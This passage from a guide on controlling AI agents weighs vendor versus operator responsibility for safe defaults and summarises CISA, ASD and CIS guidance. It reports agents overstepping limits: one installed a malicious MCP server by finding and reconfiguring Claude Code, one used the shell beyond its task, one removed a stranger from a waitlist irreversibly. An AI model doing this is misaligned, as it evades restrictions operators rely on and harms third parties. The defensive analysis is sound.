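Agents find workarounds too. Gore asked the unprotected Pi agent to install a malicious MCP server, a program that gives an agent extra tools. Pi does not support such servers, so the agent searched the disk, found a copy of Claude Code and installed the server there. Pi's limitation was not meant as a security control, but an agent could avoid a deliberate restriction in one program just as easily if it could reconfigure other programs. A sandbox that confined the agent to its own folders would have prevented the installation.

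Some restrictions interfere very little with an agent's work because they remove something it doesn't need. In a small experiment by Goel, an agent's task required only reading and writing files, but in four of ten runs it went beyond the task by using the shell. Removing the shell would not have stopped it from finishing. An operator who wants enforcement with little disruption should start with tools and permissions that no current task needs.

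### Vendor or operator?

People disagree about who should bear these costs. The IBM developers disagreed about who is to blame when an agent fails. One called the agent "just a tool for the office worker" and blamed the worker, while another thought it wrong to fire an employee for something the agent did.

Part of the argument for making vendors responsible is that a vendor can protect every new installation by changing a default once, whereas thousands of operators would each have to find the setting and understand it. Enrolment in two-step login rose sharply once Google and GitHub stopped leaving it to users. Vendors also know their own code, while an operator can hardly be expected to guess that adding "rm" to a list of refused commands in OpenClaw blocks nothing. And a vendor that leaves protection to its customers benefits from the convenience of an open product while the customers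 suffer the breaches.

The argument for letting the operator decide is that the operator knows the particular use. One of the IBM developers works on an agent for bank customers, who may need to see a transaction number that a general filter would hide. No vendor can know which web addresses a hospital's agent needs or which of the hospital's files are confidential. A default that suits nobody is also dangerous, because an operator tired of interruptions may switch off the whole control when a small exception would have been enough.

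The two arguments are mostly about different decisions. A vendor can build in rules that are right in nearly every installation, such as forbidding an agent to change its own approval settings, but the operator has to supply the list of permitted addresses. The arguments conflict over what a setting's default value should be.

Here the vendor should usually choose the protective value, because operators notice a default that is too strict sooner than one that is too loose. This reasoning holds only if operators can easily make narrow exceptions. Vendors should therefore also measure how many customers turn the control off altogether, because a default that most customers turn off protects few of them.

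Responsibility can also be unclear when more than one team or organisation is involved. Fifteen of the IBM developers described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or seemed outside their job. One had to work around a vulnerability in a tool they depended on because the team behind the tool did not consider the vulnerability a priority. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular also left responsibility unclear. A plan should therefore name one owner for each setting, even when two organisations could change it.

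### What official guidance expects of each

The guidance from CISA and its partners assigns most design work to developers, including creating points where a person can interrupt the agent and giving each agent a separate identity. The agencies recommend that developers and vendors build in fail-safe defaults, ways to return to an earlier version, and a ban on agents changing their own privileges. During deployment, vendors and operators share responsibility for isolation, constraints that agents cannot override, audits, and human approval for actions such as network access or deleting critical records. The agencies say system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

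The guidance does not settle the dispute over defaults. Its advice on secure defaults at deployment is for both vendors and operators, and it does not divide the work between them. One list also recommends "do-not-do" rules alongside hard constraints, so an operator who copies that list into a plan will have to mark which entries depend on the model following them.

The Center for Internet Security's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026) is mainly for enterprises that use agents. The Center's summary of the guide calls for strict lists of permitted tools, limited privileges, human approval for every high-impact action, and exact checks on each proposed action before it runs. It separates agents that a provider runs, agents that the enterprise runs and agents on a local machine, because whoever runs the agent controls its memory, logs and tools. This is a useful way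 to divide responsibility, since an enterprise can test its own firewall but has to ask the provider for evidence about an agent on the provider's servers.

The two guides also differ in how far they encourage adoption. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access. The Center for Internet Security, which wrote its guide with the security companies Astrix and Cequence, aims to help enterprises use agents safely in ordinary business. An operator who follows the agencies' advice will need fewer enforced controls, because the agent will have less to damage.

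### Choosing a step

Four criteria help decide how far to strengthen a control. Severity and reversibility determine how much enforcement is worth, and the agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The other two, how precisely the rule can be stated and how often people need exceptions, determine whether enforcement will work.

Reversibility can matter even when the harm is small. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that booked gym classes and removed another customer from a waiting list, then could not put that person back. "Do not change other customers' bookings" is an exact rule that a customer's assistant should never need to break, so the booking system should enforce it through the account's permissions.

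The following examples apply the criteria to an agent in a company.

| Action | Severity | Can someone undo it? | Is the rule exact? | Exceptions | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing its own approval settings | High | Perhaps not in time | Yes | Almost never | Fixed behaviour |
| Contacting an unlisted address | High if it holds confidential data | No, once data has left | Yes | Frequent at first, then rare | Protective default; locked setting where data is confidential |
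| Deleting customer records | High | Only from a backup | Yes | Occasional | Locked setting, with human approval for exceptions |
| Sending an unsuitable email to a customer | Varies | No | No | Hard to define | Human approval and a limit on the number of messages |
| Writing code in the wrong style | Low | Yes | Partly | Frequent | Instruction to the model |

The email is the hardest case because the harm may be serious but nobody can write a complete rule for a suitable message. An operator can still enforce a cruder limit, such as ten messages an hour, and leave the judgement to a person. The operator can also make sending reversible by having the mail system hold each message for five minutes. Somebody then has a chance to stop a mistake, so the approval matters less.

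Operators often have to guess how many exceptions people will need. For actions that can be undone, they can instead run the rule for two weeks in a mode that records what it would have blocked but lets everything through. If it would have blocked only three legitimate requests, enforcing it will cause little disruption, but if it would have blocked 300, the rule needs work first. This trial is unsuitable for severe and irreversible actions, because an attack might come during those two weeks. Operators should block these actions from the start and add exceptions as legitimate tasks fail.
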